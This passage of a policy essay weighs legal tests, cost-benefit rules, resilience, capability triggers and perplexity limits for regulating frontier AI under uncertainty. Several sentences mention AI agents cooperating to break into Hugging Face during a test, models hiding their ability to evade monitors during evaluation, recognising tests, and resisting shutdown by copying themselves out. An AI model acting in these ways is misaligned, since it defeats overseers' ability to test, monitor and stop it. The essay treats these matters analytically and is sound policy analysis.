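The benzene decision interpreted one workplace law, so it wouldn't bind an AI regulator working under a different law. If Congress used similar wording for AI, the invented model would be a close case. If all million victims were American, the average resident's chance of being killed would be about 1 in 34,000 over ten years, which falls between the Court's two examples. A regulator could argue that 10,000 expected deaths are plainly significant in total. It would have more trouble showing that the experts' estimate was probably not far too high.

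Since *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm*, a 1983 case about car safety, courts have also required agencies to examine the relevant data and explain how the facts support their decisions. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court required clear permission from Congress for agency decisions of vast economic and political importance. Requiring licenses for frontier models might well be such a decision, and Congress has not given any agency a general power to do so.

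Phillips-Robins notes that the Supreme Court has sometimes allowed agencies to treat small, uncertain risks of disaster as zero. Phillips-Robins proposed telling agencies not to ignore a risk merely because its probability falls below an arbitrary threshold.

### How the White House counts distant harms

Before an agency issues a major rule, it usually has to estimate the costs and benefits. Circular A-4, the White House's guide to doing this, affects how much weight those estimates give to long-range harms. *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4* reports that the guide's 2023 revision applied to proposed rules from March 2024. The Trump administration rescinded that revision in February 2025 and restored the 2003 version.

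The 2023 guide normally discounted later costs and benefits by 2% a year, while the 2003 guide uses 3% and 7%. For the invented model, a 1% chance of a million deaths is 10,000 expected deaths. At about $13 million per death, roughly the figure US agencies use, preventing them is worth about $130 billion before discounting.

| When the harm would occur | Value today at 2% | At 3% | At 7% |
|---|---|---|---|
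| In 10 years | $107 billion | $97 billion | $66 billion |
| In 50 years | $48 billion | $30 billion | $4 billion |

If the harm were ten years away, a restriction that removed most of the danger for a few billion dollars would be worthwhile under either version of the guidance. If it were fifty years away and discounted at 7%, the restriction might not be worthwhile. The change of guidance therefore matters most for the most distant harms, whose probabilities are also the least reliable. The calculation doesn't make the original 1% estimate more reliable, and a court could still ask where it came from.

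### Publishing a model as speech

Even a restriction with a good cost-benefit case could violate the First Amendment. Vagle points out that it is unclear whether a model's weights count as speech. If they do, requiring a licence to publish them could be a prior restraint, a rule that prevents speech instead of punishing it afterwards.

Courts rarely accept prior restraints, which block speech before it is published. In 1971 the Supreme Court let newspapers publish the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. Justice Stewart wrote that he could not say disclosure would surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable damage". The harm from the hypothetical model would be irreparable but hardly immediate. A 1% chance of that harm over ten years is about 1 in 1,000 a year, so a licensing rule would almost certainly fail Stewart's test.

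The government would have a better chance if a court saw the rule as controlling what a model can do, regardless of the ideas it expresses. The government would then have to show that the rule would materially reduce a harm that is "real, not merely conjectural", as a 1994 Supreme Court case about cable television put it. That is close to the European test. The company could reply that the rule achieves little if a foreign open-weight model can already do the same things.

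The dispute over encryption offers only partial guidance on restricting access to model weights. In *Bernstein v. United States* (1999), a federal appeals panel held 2–1 that licensing the export of encryption source code was an unconstitutional prior restraint. The court withdrew the opinion when it agreed to rehear the case, so the ruling is not binding precedent. Weights may also be less like speech than source code, because programmers read code to exchange ideas and nobody reads weights for that purpose.

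The government can usually classify only information that it owns, produces or controls, which leaves out most research at private AI companies. Nuclear weapons are an exception, because the Atomic Energy Act restricts certain information about them from the moment anyone creates it.

In 1979 the government used that law to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article about the hydrogen bomb. A judge blocked the article for about six months, but the government dropped the case after a newspaper published similar material. Congress could write a comparable law for AI, but it would be harder to decide what to restrict, because the same discovery might improve both a medical model and a model that helps with weapons.

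### What current measures require

The table orders current and proposed measures by how much the government must show about the danger of a particular model, from least to most.

| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | What brings it into effect | Would it stop the invented model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force | Training computation and, for the main duties, company revenue | No |
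| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect in January 2027 | Similar | No |
| US rule on remote computing | In force | Who would use the chips | No, if training is already finished |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Bill before Congress | Superintelligence or a listed "precursor" trait | Yes, if it has such a trait |
| EU power to restrict or withdraw a model | In force | A necessary and appropriate request, in practice backed by an evaluation | Possibly |
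| Anthropic's draft bill | Leaked draft | Proof in court of an imminent catastrophic risk | Almost certainly not |

The California and New York laws require little evidence because they don't restrict access. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risks, and to report serious incidents to the state. New York's RAISE Act has similar requirements. The version that the legislature first passed would also have prohibited releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the final law dropped that ban. Under both laws, the company in the invented case could publish the weights as long as it made the required disclosures.

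The chip rule restricts access regardless of how dangerous any model is. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access...* (2026) describes the rule, which took effect on 19 November and requires licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. Export controls need less public justification than most rules because a 2018 law exempts them from ordinary court review of agency reasoning. A company can still bring a constitutional challenge, but it usually can't ask a judge whether the evidence was good enough. Anthropic's suspension of Fable 5 in June shows how quickly such controls can affect a model that is already public.

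The strictest proposal, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, requires no evidence that a particular model would cause harm. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced it in September. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI...* (2026), it would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain precursor traits, and pause the development of advanced AI. An official would have to decide whether a model had one of those traits, but not how likely it was to cause a catastrophe. The traits would serve as a proxy for danger, much as computing power does in Europe, but a harmless model that met the definition would face far greater consequences.

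Congress can do this because American courts require much less evidence from legislators than from agencies. In *FCC v. Beach Communications* (1993), the Supreme Court wrote that ordinary economic laws may rest on "rational speculation unsupported by evidence or empirical data". If Congress itself banned the invented model, the 1% would be more than enough, unless a court decided that the ban restricted speech. An agency that imposed the same ban under a general safety law would have to defend the estimate. People who distrust long-range forecasts therefore have more reason to worry about statutes than about agency rules, since courts scrutinize weak forecasts less in statutes, and statutes are harder to repeal.

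Anthropic's draft bill, which Politico published in October, would require the government to prove the most. The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) reported that the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Safety advocates called the draft weaker than the main bill already before Congress. The draft would also override some state laws, though Anthropic said it would rewrite that part.

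Requiring imminence protects companies from restrictions based on speculation about distant harms. It may work well for a model on a company's servers, because a court can still order the company to switch it off when the danger grows, but it works badly for open weights. In the invented case, the chance of the attack in any given month is about 1 in 12,000, so the government would lose if it went to court before publication. If it waited until someone was preparing an attack, it could easily prove the danger was imminent, but the attacker would already have a copy of the model.

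## Which policies hold up if the forecasts are wrong?

Before choosing a policy, planners can ask how badly it would turn out if the forecast behind it were wrong. Lempert, Popper and Bankes, whose RAND study supplied most of the definition of deep uncertainty, developed a method for this called robust decision making.

### Robust decision making

The analysts work in four steps:

1. They list the available policies, the things nobody can predict, and what would count as failure.
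2. They run each policy through a computer model under hundreds or thousands of combinations of the unknowns. Each combination is one possible future.
3. They look for what a policy's failures have in common.
4. They change the policy to deal with those failures and run it again.

A robust policy performs acceptably in most of the futures considered, even if another policy would do better in any particular one. Analysts assign probabilities only at the end, if at all. By then they know which conditions would make a policy fail, and it is easier to argue about whether those conditions are likely than to agree on probabilities for all the futures.

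Lempert and another RAND researcher, David Groves, tried this with the Inland Empire Utilities Agency, which manages water in a fast-growing area east of Los Angeles. They ran its long-term plan through hundreds of futures with different rainfall, demand and costs. The plan tended to fail when three things happened together: the climate became drier, less rain soaked into the ground, and climate change reduced the water the region could import. Lempert and Groves recommended that the agency immediately store more groundwater and recycle more water, then watch the balance of supply and demand. It would pay for extra efficiency measures and storm-water capture only if shortages were approaching. Versions of the plan that adapted like this failed in far fewer futures, and nobody had to agree on how much the climate would change.

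Attempts to do the same for AI policy have been incomplete. Commey's comparison of four release policies covers roughly the first two steps. Other researchers have sketched simulations in which companies, regulators and users each follow simple rules, but a government can't learn from a sketch which policies fail under which conditions.

Analysts already have some of what they need for a fuller analysis. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Risk Mitigations* collects more than 2,200 measures from 47 frameworks, which gives them plenty of policies to test. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) maps the steps from hazard to harm for six dangers, including cyberattacks and both sudden and gradual loss of control. In *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster to Estimate Its Costs*, Carpenter (2026) suggests that the US government estimate losses by having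 hypothetical AI disasters priced, as it has long required insurers to do for terrorist attacks, since an insurer can price the damage from an attack without knowing how likely it is.

People's reactions are the hardest part to estimate. A usable model would need to estimate how many attackers switch to another AI system when a government restricts one, how fast defenders make repairs, and what ordinary users lose in the meantime. Researchers could get rough figures for hacking from what happened in 2026, but for loss of control they would have to make up nearly every number, so the results would mostly reflect their own opinions.

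### An example with software repairs

A very small version of the method is possible by hand. Suppose a new model is extremely good at finding software flaws, and the government wants defenders to repair the worst ones before attackers get a similar tool. Nobody knows whether the repairs will take 3, 6 or 12 months, or whether an open-weight model will catch up in 2, 4, 7 or 12. That makes 12 possible futures. A policy succeeds if

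$$\min(r, L) \ge R$$

where $r$ is how long the restriction lasts, $L$ is how long the open-weight model takes to catch up, and $R$ is how long the repairs take, all in months. Assume also that paying the people who maintain the software would halve the repair time.

| Policy | Futures in which it succeeds, out of 12 |
|---|---|
| Restrict for 3 months | 3 |
| Restrict for 12 months | 6 |
| Restrict for 3 months and pay for repairs | 7 |
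| Restrict for 9 months and pay for repairs | 9 |
| The same, but stop once repairs are done or an open-weight model catches up | 9 |

Paying for repairs raises the success rate of the three-month restriction more than extending it to twelve months does. The policy in the last row succeeds as often as a fixed nine-month restriction but lasts just under three months on average. It works only if officials promptly learn that the repairs are done or that a rival has caught up.

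In the three futures where even the last policy fails, the open-weight model arrives before the repairs are finished. No restriction on the original model can help then, so the government needs a way to limit the damage from unrepaired flaws.

The counts depend on which futures were included, so they are not probabilities. Adding five more futures in which open-weight models take two years to catch up would make long restrictions look better, even with no new evidence about those models.

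### The case for resilience

Kapoor and Narayanan argued for resilience in a May 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, responding to the journalist Derek Thompson, who had suggested that AI's dangers might justify "extraordinary" rules against selling some models. They use a sliding scale to judge how extraordinary a measure is, based on three features: it targets a harm that has not been demonstrated, it burdens people who would not cause that harm, and it bypasses normal lawmaking. An emergency order against publishing model weights could have all three. The same ban passed by Congress would have the first two, and funding for hospitals to replace insecure software has none.

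Kapoor and Narayanan also object that restriction relies on a single point of control. Efforts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons worked to some extent because a bomb needs enriched uranium, which is hard to get. Even so, they took an international inspectorate, decades of diplomacy and sometimes military force. Kapoor and Narayanan think AI has no such ingredient. Advanced chips come close, as Barnett's proposals assume, but each year people need fewer of them to reach the same capability. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of GPT-3, which took at least $4.6 million of computing to train in 2020. Two years later, another company offered the same performance for a tenth of that. If a government relies almost entirely on controlling access, one cheaper training method could expose the whole society at once.

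Resilience relies on several defences. *How can policymakers manage AI risks under uncertainty?* describes a guide, written by three researchers with support from Mila, an AI institute in Montreal, that gives resilience three aims: reduce vulnerabilities, limit how far harm spreads, and keep the capacity to adapt. A bank can pursue all three without a forecast by repairing its software, keeping its payment system separate from its email so that one break-in can't reach both, and rewriting its procedures after each incident.

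Bernardi and colleagues trace AI harms through five stages: someone develops a capability, it spreads, someone uses it dangerously, the use causes an initial harm, and that harm has wider effects. Access restrictions work on the first two stages and resilience on the other three. The table gives examples for each of those three, drawn from Bernardi and colleagues, Kapoor and Narayanan, and ordinary public health.

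| Aim | Cyberattack on a power grid | Biological attack |
|---|---|---|
| Make an attempt harder | Detect intruders early; agree with other countries to prosecute them | Screen orders for synthetic DNA; track who gets dangerous materials |
| Keep an attempt from succeeding | Pay people to report flaws; use AI to search for flaws in the grid's software | Have trusted experts look for gaps in the controls; improve ventilation |
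| Limit the damage | Keep spare equipment and rapid repair plans | Detect outbreaks early; prepare to make vaccines quickly |

Screening DNA orders also restricts access, but to materials instead of models. It still fits Kapoor and Narayanan's argument, because a physical sample is harder to copy than a file. It also burdens fewer people, since it affects someone who orders part of a dangerous virus but not a student who asks a chatbot about viruses.

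Kapoor and Narayanan's evidence from cybersecurity is more open to dispute. They point out that automated tools have for years been better than people at finding flaws. Anyone could download these tools, and they came to be used mainly for defense, partly because defenders have fuller access to their own systems. But turning a flaw into an attack usually still took human skill, and Mythos did that for one Windows flaw in 31 minutes. Kapoor and Narayanan concede that earlier changes were painful too, with 15-year-olds able for a while to bring down major shopping sites.

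### Three replies

Building resilience takes time, and a restriction can provide some. A hospital can't replace its old equipment in the month after a new model comes out. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that good pre-release testing could give defenders longer to prepare. They object mainly to permanent controls, and ask supporters of restrictions where they would stop, such as whether they would require approval for every new model or prevent researchers from moving abroad. That is a fair question, and a supporter who wants only a three-month delay should be able to answer it.

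Governments have also had years to invest in resilience and have done little. In 2023, CLTR's *Strengthening Resilience to AI Risk* judged the United Kingdom "inadequately resilient" to risks from AI. Kapoor and Narayanan attribute the lack of progress in the United States to the political system, which has many ways to block a decision. Resilience needs legislation, funding and cooperation among many agencies, whereas a president acting alone can restrict a company. They add that restrictions are satisfying because the burden falls on the companies that create the danger. This explanation is plausible, but it weakens their case, since a policy that governments rarely manage to carry out may protect people less than a cruder one they can adopt quickly. Kapoor and Narayanan could answer that a government too disorganised to protect hospitals is unlikely to run a good licensing system.

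Self-interest might persuade some governments to spend more on recovering from AI accidents. In a RAND paper, *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, Jackson (2026) argues that a country that recovers quickly from AI accidents could gain more from AI than the country that developed it first. Jackson expects accidents whatever anyone does, drawing on the sociologist Charles Perrow's argument that in complicated systems with little slack, small failures combine in ways nobody foresees. In a 2026 survey of companies using AI, only one in five had a mature way to govern autonomous agents.

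The most serious objection to relying on resilience is that it may not help against loss of control. Jackson finds that resilience becomes more valuable as AI risk grows more severe, but his four imagined futures all lie between extreme abundance and human extinction. Bernardi and colleagues apply their framework to a gradual loss of control, in which people hand more and more decisions to AI. A society could notice this and take back some of those decisions. But if AI systems could resist every attempt to shut them down, recovery might be impossible. Spare transformers and offline backups would help with an incident like the Hugging Face break-in, which people were able to stop.

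Bernardi and colleagues describe adaptation as a complement to limits on AI capabilities. Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* (2026) also recommends both. It proposes compulsory government testing of the most advanced models before release, legal limits on the most dangerous capabilities, and more spending on resilience.

### Triggers

A trigger connects a restriction to something people can observe. It needs five parts, and a vague version of any one of them can make the others useless. Here is an invented example:

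| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| What officials measure | The share of simulated attacks on a company's network that a model completes without help |
| Threshold | Half |
| Response | The developer may offer the model only to selected users |
| Who decides | A government testing institute, with appeal to a court |
| When it lapses | After six months, or sooner if an open-weight model reaches the same score |

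When restrictions are triggered by a model reaching a set capability threshold, officials need to know what that model can do this month, but they don't need to know whether AI will be able to shut down a national power grid in 2040. Supporters and critics of restrictions can agree on the threshold in advance even if they expect different results. A critic gives up little by accepting it if they think no model will reach it soon.

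Some forecasting remains, because a response takes time to put in place. Suppose a government needs $R$ months to respond, and the length of task that models can complete doubles every $D$ months. To be ready in time, it has to set the threshold at

$$\text{threshold} = \frac{\text{dangerous level}}{2^{R/D}}$$

If models become dangerous when they can complete 40-hour hacking tasks and a response takes eight months, the threshold for responding should be 10 hours if the length of task they can complete doubles every four months, and 2.5 hours if it doubles every two. Forecasters can be scored on predictions about the next eight months, unlike predictions about the next thirty years. But the 40-hour figure is also a guess, and no test can confirm it before a model can complete tasks that long.

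### The proposal to limit capability

On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, put forward the most ambitious trigger under discussion. In *People must remain in control of the future*, they proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. A company would have to show that its safeguards were good enough before passing each limit, and the limits could loosen as safety methods improve and people become more capable. They said the first limit should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do.

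Altman and Brockman want the rules to be shared so that careful companies don't fall behind. They say OpenAI's pause in September put it at a real competitive disadvantage. However, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the two did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen if a company broke the rules. Of the five parts of a trigger, the proposal has a suggested measure and the outline of a response. The blogger Downes (2026), in a commentary that shares the proposal's title, *People must remain in control of the future*, called it a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That criticism would be unfair if only an outside body could raise the limit, but nobody has proposed such a body yet.

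Their suggested measure is perplexity, which describes how well a model predicts text. OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, had argued for it eight days earlier and published the company's own figures. A language model reads text in small pieces and gives each possible next piece a probability. If it gave the pieces that actually came next the probabilities $p_1$ to $p_N$, then

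$$\text{perplexity} = \left(\frac{1}{p_1 \times p_2 \times \dots \times p_N}\right)^{1/N}$$

Lower perplexity is better. A model that gave four correct pieces probabilities of 50%, 25%, 50% and 25% has a perplexity of about 2.8, meaning it was about as unsure as if it had been choosing among 2.8 equally likely pieces each time. Researchers often use the logarithm of perplexity, called loss.

Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that perplexity has remained a useful measure of progress while many benchmarks became obsolete. Perplexity also reflects gains from more efficient training, which thresholds based on computing power, like the one in the EU's AI Act, don't capture.

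Loss measures only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Companies then use reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for solving problems and behaving well. Anthropic's chief science officer replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan gave Anthropic's loss figures and offered to work on shared measures, but listed three drawbacks of using loss as a limit.

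One problem with a limit on loss is that it misses what reinforcement learning adds. According to 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report on Anthropic's response to a proposed AI speed limit, OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's overall measure of capability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but also a lower capability score, 137 against 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped the less capable model first. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the blogger thezvi (2026) found little difference between OpenAI's perplexity figures for GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years apart, so a regulator who watched only perplexity would have missed nearly all the progress in between.

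Kaplan also thinks loss is easy to game. A company could change its training to make loss worse while keeping the model just as capable, giving up almost nothing. His other worry is that companies would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more likely to produce models that depart from what people intended. Anthropic uses thousands of practice environments for this stage and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents. According to Lorica, Anthropic also warned that companies held at a limit could spend the time finding better training methods. The next model might then be a bigger jump than the limit was meant to allow.

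Comparing companies is also difficult because, as thezvi points out, they divide text into pieces differently. Suppose two models each give a sentence a total probability of 1 in 1,000. If one divides it into three pieces and the other into six, their perplexities are 10 and about 3.2, even though they predicted the sentence equally well. Companies could fix this problem by averaging over characters, but they would still have to agree on which text to use and keep it out of everyone's training data.

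Kaplan would keep loss as one measure and add three more: a finished model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. These are closer to what people fear but harder to measure accurately, since a model good at evading monitors might hide that skill during the test.

### How triggers fail

A trigger can't respond to a danger its test doesn't measure. OpenAI could not have learned from a hacking-skill score that its agents would cooperate to break into Hugging Face. Companies can account for missed dangers by treating an inconclusive result as a failed test, as Anthropic did with Claude Opus 4. This approach becomes burdensome if models get better at recognising tests, because then nearly every result is inconclusive and the trigger turns into a permanent restriction.

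People can also move the threshold. OpenAI dropped its persuasion rating in 2025. It may have had good reasons, but a company that writes, measures and revises its own threshold can always find a reason to change it when a valuable model is about to cross it. Leaving a threshold alone can also be a mistake. As training becomes more efficient, increasingly capable models stay below the EU's unchanged computing threshold. A simple compromise would be to let officials change a threshold only for models whose training has not yet begun.

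### Five policies in three futures

The table compares five policies in three futures, based on judgment rather than measurement. In the first, AI improves slowly for decades. In the second, it improves fast and criminals misuse it, but people can cope with the damage. In the third, it improves fast and people lose control of it unless someone prevents this.

| Policy | Slow progress | Fast progress, manageable misuse | Fast progress, loss of control |
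|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting duties | Some wasted paperwork | Helps defenders see what is coming, but stops nothing | May give a warning, if there is time to act on it |
| Resilience spending | Still useful against ordinary hackers and epidemics | Very useful if it starts early enough | Contains small incidents, but not a lasting loss of control |
| Temporary release to selected users | Costs a few months of benefits | Useful if defenders use the time | Little help, since the company still runs the model |
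| Licensing | Protects large firms from competition and is hard to repeal | Can require safeguards, but not on foreign open-weight models | Could help if it covers training and internal use |
| Ban | Very large losses for little safety | Large losses, including tools for defenders | Could prevent it, if most countries enforce the ban |

Reporting duties and resilience spending hold up best if the forecasts are wrong. Neither does much damage in any scenario, and a government that adopted both would have little to regret if AI stalled. Resilience isn't cheap, but hospitals and power grids already need better protection. These policies are robust only in the sense that they are rarely a bad idea. Neither would reliably prevent a loss of control, so they are not enough in the scenario where that is the danger.

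Temporarily limiting release to selected users also does tolerably well in the first two columns, provided the limit really is temporary. A trigger helps because it can end the restriction when defenders finish their work or a rival model makes it pointless.

Licensing is the hardest policy to rate because so much depends on its scope. Requiring a licence to sell a model would have done nothing to prevent the Hugging Face break-in, which happened during a company's own test. A licence requirement for training or running models might have prevented it, if it came with rules about isolating the model. But that would give officials much more power over private research, and they would probably still have it if AI progress turned out to be slow.

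A ban is clearly worse than a temporary limited release in the first two futures and possibly much better in the third. Legislators could reduce the losses by passing a law now that halts development only after a specified event, such as a model copying itself to outside computers and resisting removal. This would work only if the event came before the disaster and they could still enforce a halt.

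Some of these conclusions require little judgment. People who disagree completely about AI can agree that attackers will keep targeting hospitals, or that a three-month delay holds back benefits for less time than a ten-year one. The ban's entry in the last column requires much more judgment, because nobody knows whether rival countries would obey a ban or whether a secret project would be safer than a public one. Someone also has to decide how much the benefits are worth, and a patient waiting for a new drug may weigh six months of delay quite differently from an official responsible for national security.

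The most important judgment is whether to include the last column in the table. Without it, there is no reason to consider a ban, since a temporary release does better in both of the other columns. People who think the future in that column is likely won't be much reassured that resilience does well in the first two. Robust decision making can help people see that they disagree about this, but analysts must judge a future realistic enough to plan for before they include it.
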